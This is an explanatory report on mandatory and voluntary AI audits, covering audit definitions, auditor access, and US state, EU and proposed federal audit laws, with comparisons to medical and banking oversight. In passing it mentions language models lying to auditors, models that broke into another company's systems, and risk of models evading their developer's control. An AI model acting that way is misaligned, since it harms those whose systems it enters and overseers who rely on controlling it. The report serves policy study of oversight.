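# Mandatory and voluntary auditing of AI systems, and who should set the standards

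## What is an AI audit, and who can carry one out?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against a stated requirement, ending in a reported finding. The idea comes from older trades, in which accountants audit company books and inspectors audit food plants and aircraft makers. In each case, someone who didn't do the work compares it with a rule, then reports to people who couldn't check it themselves. Customers, insurers and governments are in the same position with AI. They have to decide how far to trust a developer, but the developer holds the model, the test results and the minutes of its safety meetings.

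Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or related assessments. Lawmakers and researchers now argue about how much of this should be compulsory and who should decide what a proper audit involves. The argument is harder to follow because people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

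### The four parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment against standards set in advance. An audit therefore has four parts: a requirement, evidence, an auditor and a reported finding. Suppose a regulator requires that a scan-reading model miss at most 5 percent of tumours. The evidence might be the model's answers on a thousand scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis, plus logs showing that hospitals run the version that was tested. The auditor weighs this evidence and reports whether the model meets the limit and how certain that finding is.

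An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test that measures what a model does or can do. "The model missed 7 percent of tumours" is an evaluation result. It becomes an audit finding when somebody compares it with the limit and vouches for the comparison. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), an early proposal from the testing organisation Apollo Research, treats evaluations as one of several checks an auditor may perform.

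Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful outputs from a system or get past its safeguards. Bogen points out that people use it for different purposes. Discovering unforeseen harms takes a broad group of testers who are free to choose their approach, while checking a particular safeguard may need specialists and a fixed protocol.

A certification is an audit that ends in a certificate, a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds a certificate for the information security standard ISO 27001 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*).

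"Assurance" has the least consistent meaning of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, uses it for the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve, graded in four AI Assurance Levels. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for an ongoing and possibly voluntary process of improvement that covers both technology and organisation, and uses "audit" for the technology alone. Here, "assurance" means the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve.

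Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this vocabulary obscures a more useful distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities generates facts, whereas the evaluation organisation METR was analysing evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Shlegeris suspects that the two tasks require very different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't separate them. He seems right about the skills, but someone still has to draw a conclusion from the facts. Brundage and colleagues would give that task to a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit.

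Shlegeris also calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusions rest on facts that the auditor saw and the reader cannot see. This arrangement lets a company share secrets with an auditor without publishing them, so he does not mean the term as an insult. But readers have to trust the auditor's judgment with no way to check it.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, a company checks itself, usually through an internal team. Verma and colleagues see this as useful for improving a product before release, but outsiders put little trust in such audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier, as when a hospital inspects the vendor of its diagnostic software before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor belongs to neither the developer nor its customer. Most of the argument over AI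 audits concerns third parties.

No single profession carries out AI audits. Homewood and colleagues consider the Big Four accounting firms, evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, management consultancies, specialist AI audit firms, security testers and law firms as possible auditors. They suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm or other experts for anything beyond a minimal review. European Union member states also authorise independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they are sold.

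A third-party auditor is not necessarily independent. Bogen looks at who controls the choice of systems, the questions the auditor may ask and the publication of the findings. If the client controls all three, an outside firm has little independence, regardless of who pays it.

Published work on AI audits often does not specify an auditor. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on system integration audits, which examine how a model works with other software, its users and its surroundings. They gathered 4,259 documents from a November 2024 search of six databases and from their own collection. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 for close analysis.

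Over half of the 58 documents specified no explicit auditor role. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 auditing approaches, aimed at 33 qualities from robustness to trust. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Much of this work therefore lacks two of the four parts of an audit, a settled requirement and an identifiable auditor, and the reviewers conclude that it looks more like evaluation than formal auditing.

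These figures describe the literature on AI audits more than the practice of auditing. About two thirds of the documents propose a method that nobody had yet applied, academic databases miss much of what firms do, and the search predates the audits of 2025 and 2026.

### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its own rules or the law say. Suppose a developer called Norvale has one main rule in its safety policy. Before releasing a model, staff must ask it 200 questions about making biological weapons, and a safety committee may approve the release only if the model answers fewer than 20 correctly. Norvale passes the audit because the auditor finds test results for all six of last year's releases, with every score under 20, and six committee approvals signed before the launches.

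Another auditor carries out an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough for the risk. She finds that the models scored low because they refused to answer, and the policy counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Nobody at Norvale tried the questions with the refusals switched off, although a determined user might find a way around them. The policy also ignores the months in which Norvale's own engineers use each model before release. Norvale fails the assessment, even though every statement in the compliance report was true.

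Compliance is easier to check, since two competent auditors should agree on whether a committee signed a form. Homewood and colleagues, who limit their proposal to compliance, describe three methods: read the policy as it stands, break it into a list of controls and look for each one, or rate how mature each process is. But a company audited only against its own policy can make the audit easier to pass by writing a less ambitious policy.

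Sharkey and colleagues argued that pure compliance audits were premature in many areas of AI because standards were still emerging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found few substantive standards in existing regulation. The law generally required developers to have some safety policy, but the policy did not always have to meet particular criteria.

Without an agreed threshold, the verdict of an adequacy assessment depends on the assessor's opinion, and a company can look for an assessor whose opinion suits it. A good external standard would ease both problems, which is a large part of why people care who writes it.

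### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor's conclusions can only be as strong as the material behind them. Writers on AI audits usually distinguish these kinds of access:

| Kind of access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs in response to the auditor's queries |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate information as well, such as the model's written reasoning or the scores behind each word it picks |
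| White-box | The model's internals: its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Company material: code, training data, documentation and internal test results |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system whatever its design. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. With access to the internals, auditors can mount stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it is capable of, and with company records they can design better-targeted tests. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum access an auditor should have may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

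How much the extra access helps depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. In one task, which used 1,650 small models, the networks estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and capacity helped more with this task than access to internals.

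Access to internals was decisive in another task, catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, gaining access to a first internal layer made the crucial difference. More capacity helped the auditor detect kinds of lie absent from its training, but deeper access did not always help.

A company that will not open its model to a fairness auditor might reasonably offer more queries instead, but extra queries look like a poor substitute for access when the goal is to catch faked answers. The fairness and faked-answer results come from toy models, and a cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources, so the exact estimates of how many queries make up for less access are not very reliable.

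Auditors can learn things from company records and staff that they cannot learn by querying the system. Homewood and colleagues list structural information (organisation charts, public policies), procedural information (internal reports), operational information (interviews about what staff do in practice) and technical information (code and monitoring systems). Norvale's compliance auditor needed little beyond test logs and signatures, while the adequacy assessor needed access to the model and the people who ran it.

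AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators should have roughly the same access as employees, usually while working in the company's offices. But working on site does not guarantee that access. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, and they could not query the model involved.

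### Four jobs inside one question

"Who should set the standards?" usually bundles together four jobs that different bodies could do.

**Writing the standard** can mean writing a rule on how an AI system must behave, such as the tumour limit, or an audit standard, which is a rule on how to do the audit. AEF-1 is an audit standard, so an evaluator can meet every item in it even when the model they examine is dangerous.

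Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent to do a given kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier of accreditation, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity.

**Supervising them.** A supervisor checks the quality of audits, for example by having another auditor repeat one with the same access.

An auditor who signs off on shoddy work might lose accreditation or pay a fine. A regulator or a court deals separately with a developer that breaks the law.

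In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies and registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that carry them out. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, with government giving final approval to its standards. They want private firms to do the audits because they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough experts to do them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US measurement and standards agency, could write test methods but has no regulatory power to punish anyone. People who want NIST to "set the standards" and people who want a PCAOB for AI may therefore disagree less than they think, since they may have different jobs in mind.

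### Between voluntary and mandatory

An audit is fully voluntary when the company decides whether to have one, picks the auditor and can keep the result to itself. With a fully mandatory audit, the law sets which companies need one, how often, and what happens if they refuse. Many arrangements fall between these, including public promises that a company can drop only by damaging its reputation. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42, for instance, have publicly committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues.

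Procurement rules give AI developers a financial reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying advanced AI, above all for health and defence. Such a rule would bind only developers that want government contracts.

Similarly, an insurer can charge more for an unaudited model or decline to cover it, and some insurers have already begun excluding AI harms from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI. The risks of developing the most advanced models are much harder to price.

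A legal safe harbour protects people who meet certain conditions. In this debate, the term covers two different arrangements. One protects auditors and researchers from lawsuits or account suspensions over good-faith testing. The other reduces a developer's liability if it submits to audits. Brundage and colleagues support carefully limited protection for auditors. They are much warier of protecting developers, and warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

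Whether an audit is mandatory does not determine how deep it goes. A law could require Norvale to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed its 200-question policy, and Norvale would pass each time.

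## Who must be audited today, and how do the duties rise with risk?

Illinois will soon require much the same audit that Norvale would pass. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York already had laws on large AI developers, but Illinois went significantly further by requiring those developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

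Whether a company must be audited depends on where it does business and how the law there measures risk. The American frontier laws measure it by the size of the developer and its models, while EU law measures it mainly by what people use a system for. The two approaches therefore cover different companies, and a system that the EU classifies as high-risk can fall outside Illinois's frontier law.

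### Illinois: a yearly compliance audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The act concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

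From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them, secures the model weights and responds to incidents, among other things. The audit duty starts on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also requires transparency reports with new models and summaries of risk from internal use, which go to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months. The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the required audit does not cover it.

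If Norvale is large enough to qualify, its auditor would find one fault that the earlier compliance audit missed. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the company manages risk from using its models internally, and Norvale's policy omits this. Norvale could fix that by adding a page to the policy. It could probably keep counting refusals as wrong answers, because the act requires it to describe its thresholds and tests but sets no minimum quality for either.

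The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The act does not mention interviews with staff or direct testing of the model, and a reluctant developer could argue that neither counts as "materials".

The Illinois General Assembly barred the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the General Assembly did not designate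 anyone to write them.

The signed report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. The emergency agency and the attorney general also receive redacted copies, which makes it hard for officials to judge whether the redactions were fair.

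A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and publicity may matter more than the money. A company can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for an unfavourable audit alone. Only the attorney general can sue.

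### California and New York: disclosure first, auditors later

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an audit. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, a much lighter duty than having to hire one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, has a similar structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats both laws and Illinois's as versions of one template, with the audit as Illinois's main addition.

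Earlier proposals were stricter. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. An early version of the RAISE Act included an audit requirement too.

Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York required a single independent audit when a developer became large enough to fall under the law, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to the Illinois audit in California or New York. The other law firms that compared the statutes also treat the Illinois audit as new, so the firms are probably right, and the news report may be based on the abandoned draft.

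California has since started to regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and both had changed so much before he signed them that older summaries are misleading.

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how auditors can apply for public designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance after misrepresentations in audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity.

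The law expressly states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, it is relevant but not conclusive that the company was audited under a recognised standard.

An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, the kind of safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues warn about. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, covers a later version that would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The enacted law includes neither the defence nor the commission.

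AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit must be registered. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report and avoid relationships that would impair their independence. A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general.

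An earlier draft would have started enrolment in 2027, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. That draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could still try to impress a client in the hope of being hired afterwards.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. That description is fair if "framework" means an arrangement that companies may choose to use. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

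The states' timetables are poorly aligned. Illinois will require audits from 2028 but will have no system for approving auditors, while California will have a registry of audit firms from 2029 but no frontier audit for them to carry out. Virginia's HB 797 concerns independent verification organisations but, like SB 813, does not require developers to use them. California's Assure Act, proposed in December 2026, is not yet law.

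### The European Union: duties that follow the use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses if the system meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Suppliers of chatbots and synthetic media tools mainly have to disclose that AI is involved. Suppliers of most other systems, such as spam filters, have no comparable duties.

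The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. It lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. It also covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if existing EU law already requires an outside assessor to check that product. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For nearly all the listed uses, the supplier does this itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. This is a first-party audit with legal consequences. A regulator can demand the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to examine it before the sale.

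Unlike suppliers of systems for the other listed uses, suppliers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or official specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. Products such as medical devices go through the assessment that their sector's law requires, which usually means a notified body for anything beyond the lowest risk class.

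Suppliers can exempt some systems from the high-risk category. If a system falls under a listed use but performs only a narrow procedural task, the supplier may conclude that it poses no significant risk and document its reasons. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties apply yet. Under the original Act, they were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the European technical standards were late. A medical device still needs any assessment the device rules already require.

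Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must test it, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act does not require a notified body or a yearly outside audit for such models. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to using independent evaluators in many cases, and the Commission can order its own evaluation.

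### The FRONTIER Act: three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would add an adequacy assessment to an Illinois-style audit. Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes all the duties of the tiers below it.

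| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
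| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a government-licensed private verifier for an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

The compliance audit in the middle tier closely follows the Illinois text, including the rules on fees and the 30-day deadline for publication. The auditor could have broader access, to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials. The audit covers a little less, since it checks only whether the company followed its own framework.

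But a company would have less freedom to write an easy framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says frameworks would have to conform to them. These requirements might catch Norvale's scoring trick, depending on how detailed they are.

The top tier would deal with Norvale's problem directly. The verifier would judge whether the framework, the developer's governance and its safeguards are good enough, and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether they are enough. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident.

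The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Verifiers therefore know what to weigh but have no clear threshold. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how many medical discoveries would justify a small chance of an engineered epidemic. The definition also permits more risk in a more useful model.

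Fines for violating these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could therefore cost $30 million, while the maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

In return for these federal duties, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Because the clause says "new", a state might be able to argue that its existing law survives. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

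A single national rule would spare developers from meeting three overlapping state laws, and it would reach companies that do no business in Illinois. But the limit on state law would take effect on enactment, while the federal framework and audit would not be due until a year later. In the meantime, companies might owe neither the state duties nor the federal ones.

Some companies would also permanently avoid an audit. For example, a retailer with $2 billion in yearly revenue might spend $400 million on developing AI over three years and train one model above the computing threshold. Illinois law would require it to be audited, but its spending is too low for the federal requirement to apply.

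Illinois's emergency agency can designate a federal law as equivalent to the state's act, so that developers who follow the federal law also comply with the Illinois act. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. This keeps the Illinois audit requirement as a minimum, whereas the FRONTIER Act's clause would remove it.

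If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

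### Assurance levels measure the depth of an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by the auditor's access, the time available and how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Unlike legal tiers, they do not determine which companies must be audited.

An AAL-1 audit covers particular systems over a limited period and relies on the company for much of its evidence. AAL-2 gives the auditor more time and access, and looks further into how the organisation works. AAL-3 relies still less on the company's good faith. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods that auditors do not yet have.

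A law could combine the two ideas by requiring, for example, AAL-1 from large developers and AAL-2 from very large ones. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act does so. Two Illinois auditors could therefore both report "substantial compliance", one after a week of reading documents and the other after three months of interviews and tests. The Illinois act makes them describe their methods, which helps expert readers, but a grade would help readers without that expertise.

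### Size, use or capability?

Size is the easiest basis for a tier, because a company knows its revenue and roughly how much computing power it used. It is also defensible, because the most capable models have generally come from the companies that spend the most, and those companies can afford auditors. Small firms avoid a cost that might put them out of business.

The weakness of these rules is that they use money and computing power as stand-ins for danger. A laboratory that spends $12 billion over three years and earns $400 million a year falls below the Illinois revenue threshold and needs no audit there. The FRONTIER Act would require it to have a compliance audit but no adequacy assessment, because its three-year revenue of $1.2 billion is far below $5 billion. If it had no revenue, it would drop to the bottom tier and need neither. This could happen to a laboratory that builds a dangerous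 model and keeps it for internal use.

Computing thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient, because developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations turned out to be useful for making weapons, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

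Tiers based on use cover everyday harm better. A small company's hiring software can treat thousands of applicants unfairly even if training it took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But use-based tiers require someone to state what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Such a model can also be dangerous when its developer uses it internally, before anyone sells it. The EU had to add separate duties for these models because its list of uses did not fit them.

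Capability is the most direct measure of catastrophic risk. Norvale's limit of 20 correct answers about biological weapons is a capability threshold, though it is badly designed. The EU also relies in part on capability, since the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk group because of what it can do, even when its training used less than 10²⁵ operations.

Somebody has to test the model before anyone knows which duties apply, and the developer usually runs the first tests. A company can therefore keep itself in a lower tier by testing badly, as Norvale did unintentionally. Capability tiers also miss the unfair hiring tool, because ranking job applicants doesn't require advanced capabilities.

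It seems sensible to use size to decide who must be tested and capability to decide how deep the audit should go, with separate rules for sensitive uses. A developer could not then avoid the first test by predicting that its model will be harmless. However, a small but dangerous model would still fall below the size threshold and escape testing, unless a regulator could apply the rules to it individually, as the Commission can.

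### Three systems under three sets of rules

In the EU, a ten-person company's software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, and because it profiles people, the company cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. From December 2027, the company will have to complete a conformity assessment, which it can do itself. SB 315 does not apply because the company has not trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would not apply either, and would leave states and cities free to regulate how employers use such tools, so New York City could keep its hiring law, which already requires an outside bias audit.

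A start-up might pay a large developer for access to its model and use it to sell a chatbot that tells patients what their symptoms may mean. In the EU, software intended for diagnosis is normally a medical device and will usually need assessment by a notified body. The AI Act's requirements will also apply from August 2028. If the chatbot only booked appointments, the start-up would have few duties beyond telling patients that they were talking to a machine.

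In Illinois, SB 315 places no duties on the start-up, although the developer that supplies the model may be required to have a yearly audit. A hospital couldn't rely on that audit to judge whether the chatbot gives safe advice, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, crimes and escape from human control, but not a wrong dose of heart medicine. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't cover a wrong dose either.

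It is less clear whether the start-up would count as a frontier developer if it obtained a frontier model's weights and trained it further. Both texts count the original training run and later modifications towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so one could read them as making the start-up a frontier developer. Even then, Illinois would require an audit only if the start-up had $500 million in revenue, and the federal text only if it spent $1 billion on AI. A large hospital group that did the same could meet the Illinois revenue threshold, so it should probably get legal advice on whether it needs an audit there.

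The last example is a new frontier model from a company that, over the past three years, took in $20 billion in revenue, including more than $500 million in the latest year, and spent $30 billion on AI.

| System | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool from a small company | High-risk; self-assessment from December 2027 | No duty | No duty |
| Diagnostic chatbot on a bought model | Usually a notified body; AI Act requirements from August 2028 | No duty for the chatbot company; possible audit of the model's developer | The same split |
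| New model from a very large developer | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports now; no compulsory yearly outside audit | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit and an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

The developer of the frontier model faces the heaviest duties in all three columns, but as of December 2026 none of these laws requires it to have an outside audit.

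## How is AI checked in medicine, banking and other regulated fields?

The start-up with the diagnostic chatbot would face a regulator in the United States too, even though SB 315 places no duties on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews all but the simplest medical devices before sale, and software that diagnoses patients usually counts as a device. Banks and aircraft makers have also had to convince regulators for years that their models and software work. All three systems are older than the debate over frontier audits and rely heavily on companies to test their own products.

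### Medicine: evidence before sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes tongue depressors, which companies can sell without an FDA review. Most AI software that reads scans is in Class II. Class III contains devices, such as pacemakers, that keep patients alive or could seriously harm them by failing.

The maker of a Class II device usually files a 510(k) submission to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own merits. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence, usually including clinical trials.

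Suppose a company wants to sell a model that detects lung tumours. It first states the model's intended use, such as flagging suspicious spots on adults' chest scans for a radiologist to check. It then runs the model on scans not used in training and compares the results with confirmed diagnoses and with an older product. FDA staff examine the study and can ask for more data or refuse clearance.

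Reviewers don't normally run the model themselves, so the review depends on the company choosing representative scans and reporting all its results. The comparison with an older product is also weak, because if that product misses many tumours, a new one can miss just as many and still be equivalent.

Manufacturers generally need to file a new submission each time they significantly modify a device, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. That rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months, so the FDA accepts "predetermined change control plans". Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, considers these plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended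 changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without filing again.

The tumour model's plan might cover retraining on images from two new brands of scanner. The company could promise to test each update on 2,000 new scans and release it only if it misses no more tumours than the current version. Reading children's scans would fall outside the plan and need a new submission. The FDA in effect approves the test in advance and trusts the company to run it properly.

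After a device is sold, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. The FDA can also inspect factories and order follow-up studies of some devices. But a failure is reported only if somebody notices it. A doctor may find a missed tumour a year later and not suspect the software.

### Banking: a second team inside the company

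Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. This guidance, SR 11-7, became the standard reference, and writers on AI auditing still cite it, but on 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

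The basic method stayed the same after the change. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, and people with enough independence from the builders validate each one, generally before its first use. They check whether the design and data make sense, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in use. The agencies call this "effective challenge" and stress that the challengers need enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works, and government examiners can also review it.

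The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They will object only when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the schedule vary with the model.

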